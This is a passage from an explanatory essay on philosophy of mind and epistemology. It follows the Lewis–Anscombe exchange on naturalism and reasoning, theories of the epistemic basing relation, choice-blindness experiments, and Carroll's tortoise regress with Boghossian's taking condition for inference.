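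She supports this by considering how someone would explain the word "valid". He would presumably give examples of good and bad arguments. For the bad ones, he would show that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, and for the good ones he would set out the form of the argument and add any unstated premises. If he then learned that naturalism is true, he could still give the same examples and sort new arguments in the same way. Anscombe asks what he would mean if he said he no longer felt confident that the good ones were "really valid", and which part of his explanation naturalism would have taken away.

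This works well against the claim that naturalism would abolish the difference between good and bad arguments, because if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, whatever brains are made of. It may not answer every doubt about reasoning, though. When Ruth infers from her grandfather's empty chair that he is ill, her premises could be true even if he has only overslept. Someone who had learned from examples to call such inferences good could still wonder how often they lead to the truth. Lewis later said he had meant something closer to this doubt.

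A defender of Lewis might also agree with Anscombe that it makes no sense to doubt all reasoning, and argue that naturalism leads to that doubt, which counts against naturalism. A reader suggested this in a comment on Reppert's article. But Anscombe asks how naturalism leads to that doubt, and the defender would have to answer without assuming that a belief with physical causes cannot also have grounds.

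Lewis said that if naturalism were true, a great scientist's conclusions would be no different from the ideas that come to someone with a splinter of bone pressing on his brain. Anscombe agrees that this is right in one way. A physiologist's description of what happened in either man's body would not include the words "valid", "true" or "false", because the physiologist would be treating what the man said merely as events. But to find out whether the scientist's conclusions are rational, we look at the reasoning he gives and ask whether they follow from it. Even if we could predict everything a man was going to say, it would still make sense to call what he said true or false.

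### When an explanation is full

Anscombe then considers a better version of Lewis's argument. Suppose he grants that no discovery about the brain could affect whether a conclusion follows from its premises. He could still say that people must actually derive their conclusions from their premises, and that they never do if natural causes fully explain what they say. Good reasoning would then be an ideal that nobody could reach. On Lewis's behalf, she compares this to a man who claims that he can kill people by willing it. Someone he has willed to die does die, but a murderer has shot the victim through the heart. The shot fully explains the death, which defeats the man's claim to have caused it.

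Anscombe replies that Lewis treats "the explanation" as though it were always one definite thing, which a causal account either provides or fails to provide. *A summary of Lewis-Anscombe (at least in part)* (2021), also by Reppert, describes her alternative, in which an explanation is full when it completely answers what we wanted to know. Someone who asks a scientist for the causes of an event wants an account based on observed regularities. Someone who asks Ruth why she thinks her grandfather is ill wants her grounds, and gets them by asking her. A complete answer to the question about causes does not answer the question about Ruth's grounds, nor does it imply that her grounds don't exist.

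A child points to the word "therefore" on page 40 of a textbook and asks why it is there. A printing engineer says that the plate had those letters at that spot and pressed them onto the paper. The child's teacher says that the next line follows from the two lines above. Neither answer has a gap for the other to fill, since the engineer can explain how the word was printed without appealing to logic, and the teacher can explain why the line follows without mentioning the printing.

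The murder is different because both explanations answer the question of what killed the man. If the bullet was enough to kill him, there is no need to suppose that an act of will did it. Whether Anscombe's reply succeeds therefore depends on whether the physiologist and Ruth are answering the same question. If Ruth is only saying what supports her belief, they are not. But when people say that Ruth concluded that her grandfather was ill because of the empty chair, while Tom concluded it because of a dream, they seem to be saying how each came to believe it.

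Anscombe was aware of this use of "because". Reppert finds four kinds of explanation in her paper. Applied to Ruth, they would be:

- a physical explanation of her belief by natural laws
- a logical explanation, which shows how the conclusion is related to the premises
- a psychological explanation of why she believes it
- a personal history, which might include how she came to know when her grandfather gets up.

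The logical explanation could hardly compete with the physical one, since it does not mention Ruth at all. Lewis needs the psychological explanation, but Anscombe thought it was not causal either. According to Reppert, this reflects a view common among Wittgenstein's followers, that reasons are not causes. Davidson later objected that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason.

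Reppert also objects that any explanation, causal or not, commits us to the existence of what it mentions. Someone who explains the presents under a Christmas tree by the generosity of Santa Claus implies that Santa Claus exists, and someone who explains a belief by reasons likewise implies that there are reasons. Naturalists make claims about what exists as well as about what causes what, so they cannot accept such explanations merely because they answer a different question.

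The objection is correct, but it does not show that naturalists have to give up reasons. They can say that Ruth's reason is her belief that he has not got up, and that this belief is a state of her brain. They would have to defend this without Anscombe's help, because she was not trying to show how nature could include reasons. At the end of her paper she said that there was no sufficiently good reason to hold naturalism. Smilde attributes to her the stronger view that naturalism is untenable. She argued only that Lewis could not refute a naturalist by accusing him of inconsistency.

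### What Lewis conceded and what he changed

Lewis published a short note with Anscombe's paper in the club's journal, the *Socratic Digest*. He admitted that "valid" was a bad word for what he had meant, and he adopted her distinction between the two senses of "because", but then used it against her. According to Reppert's *Distinguishing two theses in Anscombe's reply to C. S. Lewis* (2021), Lewis argued that on a naturalist view we never think a conclusion because it follows from its grounds, but only because certain earlier events have happened. In that case, he wrote, the fact that it follows does not seem to make us any more likely to reach the truth.

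Lewis later told the theologian Norman Pittenger that the chapter had a "serious hitch" in it and needed rewriting. Smilde counted Lewis's changes in vocabulary for the new edition. "Irrational" appeared twelve times in the old chapter and does not appear in the new one. "Valid" and "validity" fell from eighteen appearances to six. Lewis also replaced "irrational" with "non-rational" throughout the following chapter, but left nine uses of "irrational" later in the book.

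The larger change is in how Lewis relates grounds and causes. *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013) points out that the revision is mainly a response to Anscombe's claim that the two do not compete. Lewis now agreed that they were different, and centred his argument on how they could coincide. Reppert concludes that Anscombe persuaded Lewis that his original argument failed, but not that every such argument must fail.

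Anscombe (1981) discusses Lewis's new chapter in the introduction to *Metaphysics and Philosophy of Mind*, where she reprinted her paper. She says that her criticisms of the first edition still seem to her just, but that they lack any "recognition of the depth of the problem". She calls the new chapter a much more serious investigation. She still complains that Lewis returns to the idea of a full explanation without examining it, and that he does not explore his crucial idea of an act of knowing determined solely by what is known. But on his question about the connection between grounds and the actual occurrence of a belief, she writes, "I think we haven't yet an answer".

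By 1981 Anscombe thought that Lewis's question was a good one and that her own paper had not answered it. This is a considerable admission, because in 1948 she might have been expected to say that the question rested on a confusion. It would rest on one if giving grounds and giving causes were entirely separate activities, since there would then be no connection to look for.

She also remarks that Lewis seems to have picked up a belief, which she did not share, that causes always work by universal laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* describes an example she took from the physicist Richard Feynman, in which someone connects a bomb to a Geiger counter near some radioactive material. The bomb will explode if the counter reaches a certain reading, but nothing determines whether the counter will reach it. If the bomb explodes, the arrangement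 has caused the explosion without making it inevitable. So Anscombe could have answered Lewis by denying that the causes of a belief make it inevitable. Her example of the printed book does not depend on this, because there she allows that the machinery determines every mark.

In the same work on causation, Anscombe says that if processes beyond her control physically predetermine her movements, her freedom is an illusion. This is consistent with what she says about the book. Ruth is not free to believe that her grandfather is in his chair when she can see that he is not, and her conclusion is no worse for that. But Lewis could ask why a physically predetermined thought can still be an act of reasoning if a physically predetermined movement is not a free action.

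### The author behind the press

The obvious objection to Anscombe's example of the printed book is that a press does not decide what to print. A reader of the blog post that quotes her talk said that the machinery does not wholly determine the marks, because somebody set it up to print what an author had written. A commenter on *Anscombe's commentary on her exchange with Lewis* (2017), another of Reppert's posts, made the same objection and compared Anscombe's claim to saying that a browser determines everything on the internet.

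This is only a minor correction to what Anscombe says about the press. Once the plates are in place, the machinery is enough to produce the marks. The author is one of the earlier causes, and he affected the page through the plates. But he does matter to whether we should believe what we read, and how much he matters depends on the kind of book.

A reader can check the proof on page 40 for herself. If a printer had dropped a tray of type and the letters had happened to fall into the same order, anyone who read them as English could follow an equally good proof. But if a biography states that Lewis fought in the First World War, the reader cannot find out whether this is true by studying the sentence. She relies on the author having known it, and would have no reason to believe it if she learned that the sentence came from spilled type. Anscombe had made a similar point in 1948, writing that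 if a man does not hold his opinions on rational grounds, we regard it as accidental when they are true and do not accept information on his word.

Facts about the press can matter too. If a worn piece of type makes every 8 in a table look like a 3, a reader who finds out has reason to distrust the table. How a machine determined the marks might discredit them, even though the mere fact that it determined them does not. Readers trust a press because it normally prints whatever the author wrote.

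A book's author matters more when we return to Haldane, who was writing about his own beliefs. The author reasons and the press only prints the result, so nobody supposes that the press reasoned, however good the proof. On the naturalist's view, a brain has no separate author to reason for it, so if Haldane reasons at all, his reasoning must be a process in his brain. The comparison with a press shows that a wholly determined process can produce a sound argument, but not that such a process can be an act of reasoning.

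Tracing the book back to its author does not settle this. If naturalism is true, earlier natural events fully explain the author's thoughts too, and Lewis would ask the same question about him as about everyone else. But the example does not show that an author whose thoughts are fully explained could not have reasoned. The blog post that quotes the talk says that Anscombe was right about determinism in general, since everything depends on what lies behind the result, but that Lewis was worried about blind physical determinism in particular. That may well be true, but the post does not explain why a blind process could not have produced an author who reasons.

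Readers of Anscombe's talk disagree about how much she claimed. Gregory Bassham, whose review Reppert's post reproduces, takes her to hold that even a strict naturalist can consistently accept that people reason. In his later article on the two theses, Reppert says that she no longer asserted this with confidence. The passage about the book does not settle the disagreement, because it concerns only whether what a book says is true and whether we have reason to think so. Bassham also reports that she found Lewis's talk of an act determined only by the truth it knows "damnably obscure", but thought he was right to be puzzled about how grounds could cause anyone to draw a conclusion.

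In 1948, Anscombe had separated the argument from the person who produces it. She said that even if we grant that a piece of writing is good reasoning, we can still ask whether the man who wrote it actually reasoned. Something else may have persuaded him, or he may have written it down "quite mechanically". Suppose that two schoolboys hand in the same correct proof, but one worked it out and the other copied it without following it. A teacher who is marking only the proofs has to give both the same mark. Asking the boys for their grounds may not show her who did the reasoning, because both can point to the same lines on the page. To find out, she could ask where each of them got the proof, or change the problem slightly and see who can still solve it. Either way she would be investigating how the proofs came about, although she already knows that they are sound.

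## Lehrer's lawyer: good grounds that did not produce the belief

In 1971 Keith Lehrer described a lawyer who understands a good argument but believes its conclusion for another reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the story, somebody has committed eight gruesome murders. The evidence indicates that the lawyer's client committed the first seven, and everyone believes that he committed the eighth too. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and a reading convinces him that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then goes back to the evidence, finds a very complicated line of reasoning which shows that the client is indeed innocent of it, and recognises that it shows this. But like everyone else, he badly wants to believe that the police have found the killer of all eight victims. The argument alone could not overcome this desire, so only his faith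 in the cards keeps him convinced.

Lehrer says that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, and that the argument gives him this knowledge. If so, the coincidence requirement is false, because the lawyer's grounds neither produced his belief nor sustain it. A mechanistic account of his brain would trace the belief back to the cards and leave out whatever justifies it.

Tom also had good grounds that did not produce his belief, but he never connected the empty chair with illness, so it is easy to say he was not justified. The lawyer has made the connection and could explain it to a jury.

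### Whether the lawyer knows

In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter defend most of what Lehrer says. They argue that the lawyer infers his client's innocence from the evidence, since he has considered it and takes it to support that conclusion. They also hold that a belief inferred from premises is based on those premises. So on their view, the lawyer's belief is based on the evidence even though the evidence has no effect on it.

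Lehrer's story is complicated, so Bondy and Carter offer a simpler one. A lawyer works for a group of brain scientists. She reasons carefully and recognises that she has good evidence of her client's innocence, but the scientists have tampered with her brain so that such evidence cannot affect what she believes about him. She would let the evidence affect her if she could. Bondy and Carter think her belief is justified, because she has not ignored or misjudged anything. But they do not claim that Lehrer's lawyer has knowledge, since he could easily have drawn a different card.

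Alvin Goldman, who holds a causal theory of justification, found Lehrer's example unconvincing. He wrote that the more clearly he imagined the cards alone fixing the lawyer's belief, the more wrong it seemed to call the belief justified. Goldman's reaction is easy to support, because the lawyer's opinion of the client does not depend on the evidence, even though his opinion of the argument does. If the cards had indicated guilt, the lawyer could have found the same argument and still have thought the client guilty. If he now discovered a mistake in the argument, he would still think the client innocent. The lawyer's argument could therefore help a juror decide whether the client was innocent, but the fact that the lawyer believes its conclusion could not.

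Some of the disagreement may come from different ways of imagining the case. In the encyclopedia's version, the lawyer without his cards would still accept the argument but would be too upset to believe its conclusion. It is hard to picture a man who says, "These facts prove that my client is innocent, but he is guilty." In a summary by Jonathan Kvanvig, which Bondy and Carter quote, public opinion would keep the lawyer without his cards from seeing that the evidence proves anything. Because the cards enable him to see the proof, a reader may naturally suppose that the proof then helps to convince him, although Kvanvig says that it doesn't. A causal theorist could agree that a lawyer whom the proof helped to convince would have knowledge. If the proof plays no part in sustaining his belief, Goldman's verdict seems the better one.

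Marshall Swain tried to keep both Lehrer's verdict and a causal theory. He proposed that a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it, or would have caused it had the actual causes been absent. Suppose the lawyer had no faith in the cards but still had the argument and still believed his client innocent. He must then also have lacked the desire to think his client guilty, since that desire would have prevented the belief. Without it, the argument would have convinced him, so Swain counts the argument as a basis for his belief.

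In Joseph Tolliver's objection, a physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to swing. She knows that either can be worked out from the other. Her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length. But if she had held both beliefs without measuring the length, her belief about the period would have supported her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore seems to imply that she bases her belief about the length on a figure she calculated from that length.

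### Davidson on the reason why someone acted

In 1948 Anscombe replied to Lewis that we cite causes and grounds to answer different questions. In a 1963 essay, Davidson argued against philosophers who denied that reasons for action are causes, and he listed Anscombe's book *Intention* among his targets. His central argument relies on the difference between having a reason to do something and doing it for that reason.

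Davidson gives the example of a man who poisons Charles. The man wants to save Charles pain and also wants him out of the way, so he has two reasons to do it. If he acted only to get rid of Charles, then wanting to save him pain is not why he did it, even though he did want that. He has the same two reasons whichever one moved him. Davidson explains the difference by saying that only one of the desires caused the poisoning. He adds that the man may be wrong about which one it was, particularly if one motive is more flattering than the other.

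Davidson's opponents said that a reason explains an action by redescribing it. When we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn, we see how his action fits into the practice of driving. Davidson agrees, but points out that a new description may mention a cause. If we say that an injured man was burned, we redescribe his injury by saying what caused it. The driver might also have known that he should signal but raised his arm to wave to a friend. The fact that signalling would have been appropriate is therefore not enough for us to say that he raised it *because* he wanted to signal.

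The argument applies equally to belief. The empty chair supports Tom's belief as much as Ruth's, but only Ruth holds hers because of it. Anscombe can say that someone who asks for Ruth's grounds is not asking for causes, but she still has to explain why the chair is Ruth's ground and not Tom's. She might say that Ruth would mention the chair if we asked her. But Tom might mention it too, if he thought citing his dream would sound silly.

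This does not prove that reasons are causes. Davidson says only that the causal view is the best account of how a reason is connected to what someone does for it, unless there is a satisfactory alternative. A philosopher who found another way to distinguish Ruth from Tom could reject the causal view. Still, "Ruth believes it because of the chair" seems to state both a ground and a cause, which gives some reason to doubt the claim that causes and grounds never compete.

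Davidson also explains how reasons could be causes even if no scientific law is about reasons. Suppose a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The event reported on page 5 then caused the event reported on page 13, but nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. Similarly, one belief could cause another even if the laws that cover the two events are about nerve cells. A physiologist who never used the word "reason" might be describing the same causes that Ruth describes when she gives her reasons. This does not answer the exclusion argument, which denies that what a belief is about makes any difference to its effects.

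### The climber and other deviant chains

In a later essay, "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson describes a difficulty for his own view. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. They gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he did not do it for that reason, or intentionally at all. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

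Sometimes the chain goes wrong outside the person's body. Daniel Bennett imagined a man who shoots at someone and misses by a mile, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that a killing is intentional only if events roughly follow the killer's plan. The pigs were not part of the plan, so this may deal with Bennett's case. It does not help with the climber, because there the chain went wrong before he had done anything. We could require the climber's belief and desire to cause a further desire to let go, which then loosens his hands, but that desire might also work by unnerving him. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action for it to be done for a reason. He later admitted that in 1963 he had expected to find a noncircular definition.

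Alvin Plantinga describes a man who suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. The man's belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but the second belief is not based on the first. This case is less puzzling than the climber's, because seeing Sylvia is no evidence that his leg hurts.

For a closer parallel, suppose that Ruth's aunt Helen comes down to breakfast and sees that her father's chair is empty, though she knows he always gets up early. Helen's husband died last winter, and the sight of the empty chair frightens her so much that for several minutes she is certain that everyone she loves is ill, including her father. The empty chair both caused and supports her belief about her father, but she did not infer from it that he was ill. A belief can therefore meet the coincidence requirement, that the same thing both produce and support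 it, without the believer having reasoned at all.

### Attempts to say what the right way is

Blake-Turner writes in a guide to acting and believing on the basis of reasons that causal theories remain popular despite such cases. Defenders of the theories have tried several ways to exclude these cases.

Kevin McCain says that a belief is based only on its direct causes. Something is a direct cause if changing it would change the belief while all the other relevant events stayed the same. Helen's belief about the chair caused her fear, and the fear caused her belief that her father was ill. If we removed her belief about the chair but kept the fear, she would still think he was ill, so her belief about the chair is not a basis for thinking so.

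McCain's theory has an awkward result for longer arguments. If Sally infers one conclusion from her premises and a second from the first, her belief in the second is not based on her original premises. McCain accepts this and says that the belief still depends on them. On his theory, what a belief is based on also depends on how finely we divide the process. Many events in nerve cells presumably occur between Ruth's belief about the chair and her belief about her grandfather. If we kept all of those events fixed, changing the first belief would not change the second, so her belief about her grandfather would have no basis either. McCain needs some way to treat those events as part of a single step while still treating Helen's fear as a separate step.

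John Turri says that a reason is someone's basis for a belief if its causing the belief manifests one of her cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a habit or disposition to form or keep beliefs in certain circumstances, such as accepting what one seems to see, or moving from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Ruth has a habit of drawing likely conclusions from what she sees, and her belief manifests it. But Helen may have a habit of expecting the worst whenever she is frightened. Turri would have to explain why this is not a cognitive trait, or accept that the chair is her basis.

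*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes another kind of theory, a dispositional account on which a belief is based on a reason if the believer is disposed to revise the belief or give it up if she loses that reason. Lehrer's lawyer would keep his belief even if his argument failed, so on this account the argument is not his basis. This seems right for him, but someone with two good reasons, either of which would convince her, might keep her belief after losing one, and it would be odd to say that her belief was based on neither.

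Ye (2020), in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, requires that the reason cause the belief, and that it do so because the person believes the reason supports the belief. Helen knows that an empty chair is a bad sign, but that knowledge is not why the chair frightens her. Ye's theory therefore doesn't count her case as basing, or that of Plantinga's man with the tea.

Ram Neta describes a harder case. Roderick is dying and thinks his life's only achievement was solving a famous problem about knowledge. A colleague then proves to him that the solution fails. Roderick believes this failure supports the conclusion that his life was worthless. He falls into despair, which causes him to believe that conclusion. Neta says Roderick has not inferred it. But if Roderick despaired partly because he believed the failure supported the conclusion, he seems to satisfy Ye's condition. Ye could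 reply that his belief about support must operate "in the right way", but she set out to explain that very phrase.

Bondy and Carter respond to Roderick by requiring more self-awareness. They say that someone bases one belief on another if she thinks her own belief in the premise is a good reason for her belief in the conclusion. They think Roderick has not made this connection. They can side with Lehrer because they do not require the first belief to cause the second.

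But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that counts against leaving causation out. Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader says. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. It does not follow that his belief that dogs bark is now based on his belief in God, since he may have acquired it as a child from encountering dogs. Bondy and Carter's view implies that the belief about dogs would be based on his belief in God.

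People may also hold beliefs on bases they are unaware of. Korcz discusses customers in a bar who are led by subliminal messages to believe that it sells hot pretzels. If they respond to such messages reliably, he says, we might credit them with knowledge, and then their belief must have a basis. This example is more doubtful than Ezekiel, since someone could say that the messages cause the belief without being the customers' reason for it.

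### Reasons people give for choices they did not make

Bondy lists one more kind of account, on which the basis of a belief depends on what the believer would say in its defence if asked. This would suit Anscombe, who thought that we learn people's grounds by asking for them. It would be a poor account if people sometimes sincerely gave reasons that could not have influenced their belief.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested this with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive in each pair. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed the participant a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six cases, he had secretly handed over the face they had not chosen. He had hidden a second card behind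 each photograph, and his sleeve covered the original as he slid the hidden card across the table.

Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. The figure rose to at most 26 per cent when the researchers added people who said afterwards that they had noticed. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they wanted to choose, and those with unlimited time noticed slightly more often. It made no difference whether the two faces were much alike.

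Most participants readily explained choices they had not made. Some of their reasons applied only to the face they had been handed, so they could not have been reasons for the original choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons clearly came from the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held was solemn. Many were too general to be about either face in particular. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest.

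Johansson and colleagues say that, on a radical reading, this casts suspicion even on the reasons people gave for choices they had really made. The experiment does not establish that, because some of those reasons may be true even if they sound just like invented ones. The researchers draw no conclusion about the mechanism, and they do not doubt that people can form very specific intentions.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch and were too embarrassed to mention it. Participants may also have looked at the photograph in front of them, found something to like and described it accurately. They would then have been right about why they liked it now, but still mistaken about their reasons for the original choice.

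The same group reported a similar result for taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the contents of the containers before asking them to taste or smell their choice again and explain it. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which extends the method to investments and pensions, says that earlier experiments found the effect even after accounting for attention, engagement and social pressure.

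The choices in these experiments are mostly about taste, where people may have no clear reasons to report. Ruth can point to two facts that support her belief, and she is less likely to be wrong about whether she used them. But the experiments show that a person can sincerely give a detailed reason that played no part in her choice. So asking people for their reasons is a fallible way to learn them, and what a person would say cannot make something her reason.

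### What a mechanistic account has to show

Suppose a neuroscientist could trace and alter every process in the brains of the people at the breakfast table. To find out whether the empty chair is why Ruth believes her grandfather is ill, the neuroscientist would first have to identify the states that represent the chair as empty and the grandfather as an early riser. She could not tell from a list of signals alone which of them, if any, had this content.

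She could then remove the state that represents the chair and see whether Ruth's belief about her grandfather disappears. If she did the same to Tom, his belief would remain, because his dream would still sustain it. But a belief can also survive the loss of a reason that was helping to sustain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two sufficient reasons to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. The table could stand on either the corner legs or the middle leg alone. If Ruth had also heard her grandfather coughing, the neuroscientist would have to remove the state that represents the cough too before she could tell what the chair contributed to Ruth's belief.

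This test would not distinguish Ruth from Helen, since Helen would also lose her belief if she no longer saw the chair as empty. The neuroscientist would have to change something else that bears on whether the chair is a sign of illness. If she made both women believe that the old man usually slept until noon, or that he had gone out to buy a newspaper, Ruth would stop thinking that he was ill and Helen would still be frightened. Unlike Helen's belief, which depends only on the chair being empty, Ruth's also depends on the facts that make the empty chair evidence of illness.

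Lehrer would say that such tests miss something, because his lawyer's belief would stay the same however the neuroscientist altered the lawyer's view of the argument, yet Lehrer thinks the argument gives the lawyer knowledge. For a causal theorist, the tests are good evidence of what a belief is based on, but they do not define basing. Someone's fears might happen to follow the evidence as closely as Ruth's conclusions do, and it is not obvious that that person would be reasoning. Bondy and Carter say that epistemologists have not agreed on an account of basing that is free of counterexamples. The neuroscientist could therefore have strong evidence that Ruth reasoned from the chair without being able to say exactly what reasoning from it is.

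## Carroll's tortoise: what it takes to draw a conclusion from premises

Seeing the empty chair leads both Ruth and her aunt Helen to believe that the old man is ill, but only Ruth infers it. We would naturally say that Ruth takes the empty chair to be a sign of illness and draws her conclusion because of that. Carroll's short comic dialogue from 1895 shows why it is hard to explain what this means.

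Lewis Carroll, who wrote the *Alice* books and taught mathematics at Oxford under his real name, Charles Dodgson, published the dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* in the philosophical journal *Mind*. Logicians had responded at once to a puzzle he published the year before, but according to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles: Introduction* (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017), none responded to this one in his lifetime. Philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic.

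### The dialogue

Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise asks him to write down a small piece of argument from the first proposition in Euclid's geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise says that some reader might accept A and B but not accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles thinks such a reader had better give up Euclid and take to football. The Tortoise then asks Achilles to treat it as a reader of this sort and to force it, by logic, to accept Z. The first three rounds go like this:

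1. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept (C): if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, as soon as he has written C in his notebook.
2. Achilles says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise asks why. Because if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, says Achilles. The Tortoise points out that this is another hypothetical, which it might fail to see. It agrees to accept it once Achilles has written it down as (D).
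3. The Tortoise now accepts A, B, C and D, and asks what would happen if it still refused to accept Z. Achilles replies that Logic would take it "by the throat" and tell it that it has no choice. The Tortoise has him write this down too, as (E): if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

When the narrator comes back some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps and says several million more are to come.

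Achilles goes wrong in the first round, when he agrees that he needs C. Z already follows from A and B. If an argument were incomplete without a premise stating that its other premises support its conclusion, adding C would not complete this one, because it would still lack a premise stating that A, B and C support Z. The Tortoise grants every premise that Achilles offers but never draws a conclusion, and granting further premises cannot replace that step.

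Logic cannot force anyone to accept a conclusion either. Z follows from A and B throughout the story, but that is not an event, and it does not make the Tortoise think Z. In Lewis's terms, the ground for Z is there from the start, but the effect, the Tortoise's thinking Z, never occurs.

Believing that some premises support a conclusion can still be useful. If a student had not noticed that Z follows, a teacher might help her by pointing out C. But such a belief cannot always be another premise in a person's reasoning, or she would never reach her conclusion.

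This is a problem for Lewis, who said that one thought causes another by "being seen to be" a ground for it. Suppose this seeing is a further thought, that the empty chair supports Ruth's conclusion that her grandfather is ill. Lewis then has to explain how this further thought helps to cause her conclusion. If Ruth must see that it too is a ground, she needs yet another thought, and so on. If it can help to cause her conclusion without being seen to be a ground, a naturalist can ask why her thought about the chair could not also have caused it without being seen to be one.

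Lewis can also be read another way. He also writes that what a psychologist would call a transition from one thought to another is, for the thinker, the perception of an implication. Perhaps, then, Ruth sees that the chair supports her conclusion and draws that conclusion in a single act. This reading stops the regress, but the seeing can no longer explain why she drew the conclusion, since nothing explains itself.

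### The taking condition

Boghossian gave the idea its best-known recent form in *What is inference?* (2012; in print 2014). According to his *taking condition*, someone who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because she takes them to support it. He credits the thought behind this condition to the logician Gottlob Frege.

Boghossian imagines a habitually depressed man who, whenever he thinks that he is having a lot of fun, goes on to think that there is a great deal of suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second directly, with nothing like Helen's fear in between, so McCain's rule that only direct causes count would not exclude the case. Yet the man has not inferred anything. According to Boghossian, this is because he does not take his having fun to support the claim that others are suffering.

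The condition would also explain why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. (The theorem is that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power.) Such a step would not lead from truth to falsehood, but an ordinary person cannot take the axioms to support the theorem without working through a proof or hearing that one exists. The taking must itself cause the conclusion in the right way, so Boghossian does not claim to have dealt with deviant causal chains.

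It is hard to say what taking premises to support a conclusion could be. If it is a belief, it seems to demand too much of simple reasoners. Suppose a child, Luke, is playing hide-and-seek. He sees his friend Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree and works out that Drew is not behind that tree, since Drew would not have left his bicycle by his hiding place. Luke seems to be reasoning, but he may have no concept of one claim supporting another.

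We could credit Luke with the simpler belief that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion, but this is Carroll's C. If Luke has to infer from it, the regress begins. If it stays in the background while he infers from the other premises, someone has to explain how a background belief differs from a premise. The obvious answer is that people base their conclusions on their premises, not their background beliefs, but basing is what the taking condition was meant to help explain.

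Suppose instead that taking is only a disposition, so that Luke takes his premises to support his conclusion if he tends to believe the conclusion when he believes them. This requires no extra belief, so there is no regress. But the depressed man is also disposed to go from one thought to another. Boghossian objects that a mere disposition looks like some thoughts simply causing others, which the condition was supposed to rule out. He adds that Luke's grasp of a rule ought to explain why he is disposed to reason as he does, and a disposition cannot explain itself.

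Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, shows that making the belief unconscious does not help. Some state in Ruth's brain, of which she is unaware, might register that her premises support her conclusion and control what she goes on to think. Its content might be general, for instance that early risers who are still in bed late are probably ill. Recognising her grandfather as a case of this and applying the general claim to him would then be another inference. Or its content might be specific to her grandfather and this morning. But Ruth can make any number of such inferences about people she has never met, so her brain could hardly store a specific state for each. It would have to derive each one from something general, which is also an inference.

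### Following a rule without consulting it

Carroll's dialogue suggests that Luke needs a rule rather than another premise, in his case *modus tollens*, which permits a step from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". A rule is not true or false, and he does not infer anything from it. Boghossian finds this view attractive, partly because it explains why people learn to make whole families of inferences together. Someone who knows nothing about space-time physics can still tell that if every Malament-Hogarth space-time lacks a Cauchy surface, and this space-time is Malament-Hogarth, then it lacks a Cauchy surface.

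It is hard to explain how the rule guides anyone. Boghossian considers a man whose rule is to answer emails as soon as he gets them. If he is following the rule, and not just acting in line with it, he answers *because of* the rule, so some state of his mind must represent it. It seems that he must then recognise that an email has arrived and conclude that he has to answer it. If following a rule always involves an inference like this one, and every inference involves following a rule, nobody can follow a rule or make an inference.

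In 2012 Boghossian concluded that people do follow rules, but that we cannot explain what rule-following is in terms of anything else. His account of inference therefore rests on a notion about as puzzling as inference itself. He also suggested that reasoning might challenge naturalism as much as consciousness does, because it is hard to see what natural process reasoning could be.

That is close to Lewis's conclusion, but the regress gives it little support. The regress arises for any reasoner that has to consult a rule before taking a step, whatever it is made of, so an immaterial mind that worked this way would be stuck in Achilles's position too.

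In *Inferential transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum try to explain how an inference can follow a rule without the thinker consulting it. They hold that the basic kind of inference is a transition between mental representations, guided by rules built into the architecture of the mind. On their account, a thinker who makes such a transition thereby implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion. She does so explicitly only if she is also disposed to endorse the transition.

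Such an account has to separate a built-in rule from an ingrained habit like the depressed man's. Much of the difference may be that the rule is more general. Someone whose mind follows *modus tollens* will draw the corresponding conclusion about bicycles, planets or anything else, while the depressed man's habit is about fun and suffering. The bigger problem, from Boghossian's point of view, is that the account seems to describe something that happens inside Luke rather than something he does.

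### Taking as a seeming

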